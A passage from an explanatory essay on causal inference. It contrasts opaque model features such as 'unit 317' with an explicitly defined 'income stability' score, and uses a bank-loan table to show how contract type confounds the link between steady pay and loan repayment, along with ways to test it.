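None of these tests shows that severity causes whatever the hospital wants to predict, such as pain, because changing an input to a model isn't the same as changing the world. Beisbart discusses a study that ran a climate model learned from data with and without the human influence on the Earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when that influence was included, which suggests that it is a cause of the warming. But he points out that this inference is safe only if changing that input leaves the other causes of warming unaffected, and scientists must already know a lot about the climate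 to judge whether it does.

### Does "income stability" predict repayment?

The bank's concept "income stability" can't depend on a hidden shortcut of this kind, because the bank calculates it with a written formula that measures how steady a person's monthly pay was over the past year. It is still unclear whether steady pay has any bearing on repayment.

Suppose the bank's records show that 90% of borrowers with even pay repaid their loans, compared with 80% of those with uneven pay. That looks like good support for the concept until someone divides the borrowers by type of contract:

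| Contract | Even pay, repaid | Uneven pay, repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 380 of 400 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Temporary | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| All | 450 of 500 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Among people with the same type of contract, even pay makes no difference to repayment. It predicted repayment only because most people with even pay had permanent contracts. The bank refused the saleswoman on commission, though her group repays 95% of the time, and lent to the warehouse worker whose contract is about to end, though his group repays 70% of the time.

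The bank can test the concept in the same ways as the severity score. It could look at a town where warehouses pay temporary staff the same amount every month, so even pay doesn't indicate a secure job. For an independent measurement, it could check a year later whether each borrower still had an income. To find out whether uneven pay itself causes missed payments, it could randomly choose half of the new borrowers with uneven pay and offer them instalments that rise and fall with their earnings. If they repay no more often than the other half, the bank has less reason to penalise uneven pay.

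If the bank had known only that unit 317 had a high value, it wouldn't have known which borrowers to compare or what to change. An explicit definition of uneven pay makes the question of whether it causes defaults precise enough to test. But answering that question requires evidence about the borrowers, because the definition would be the same whether or not uneven pay caused defaults.
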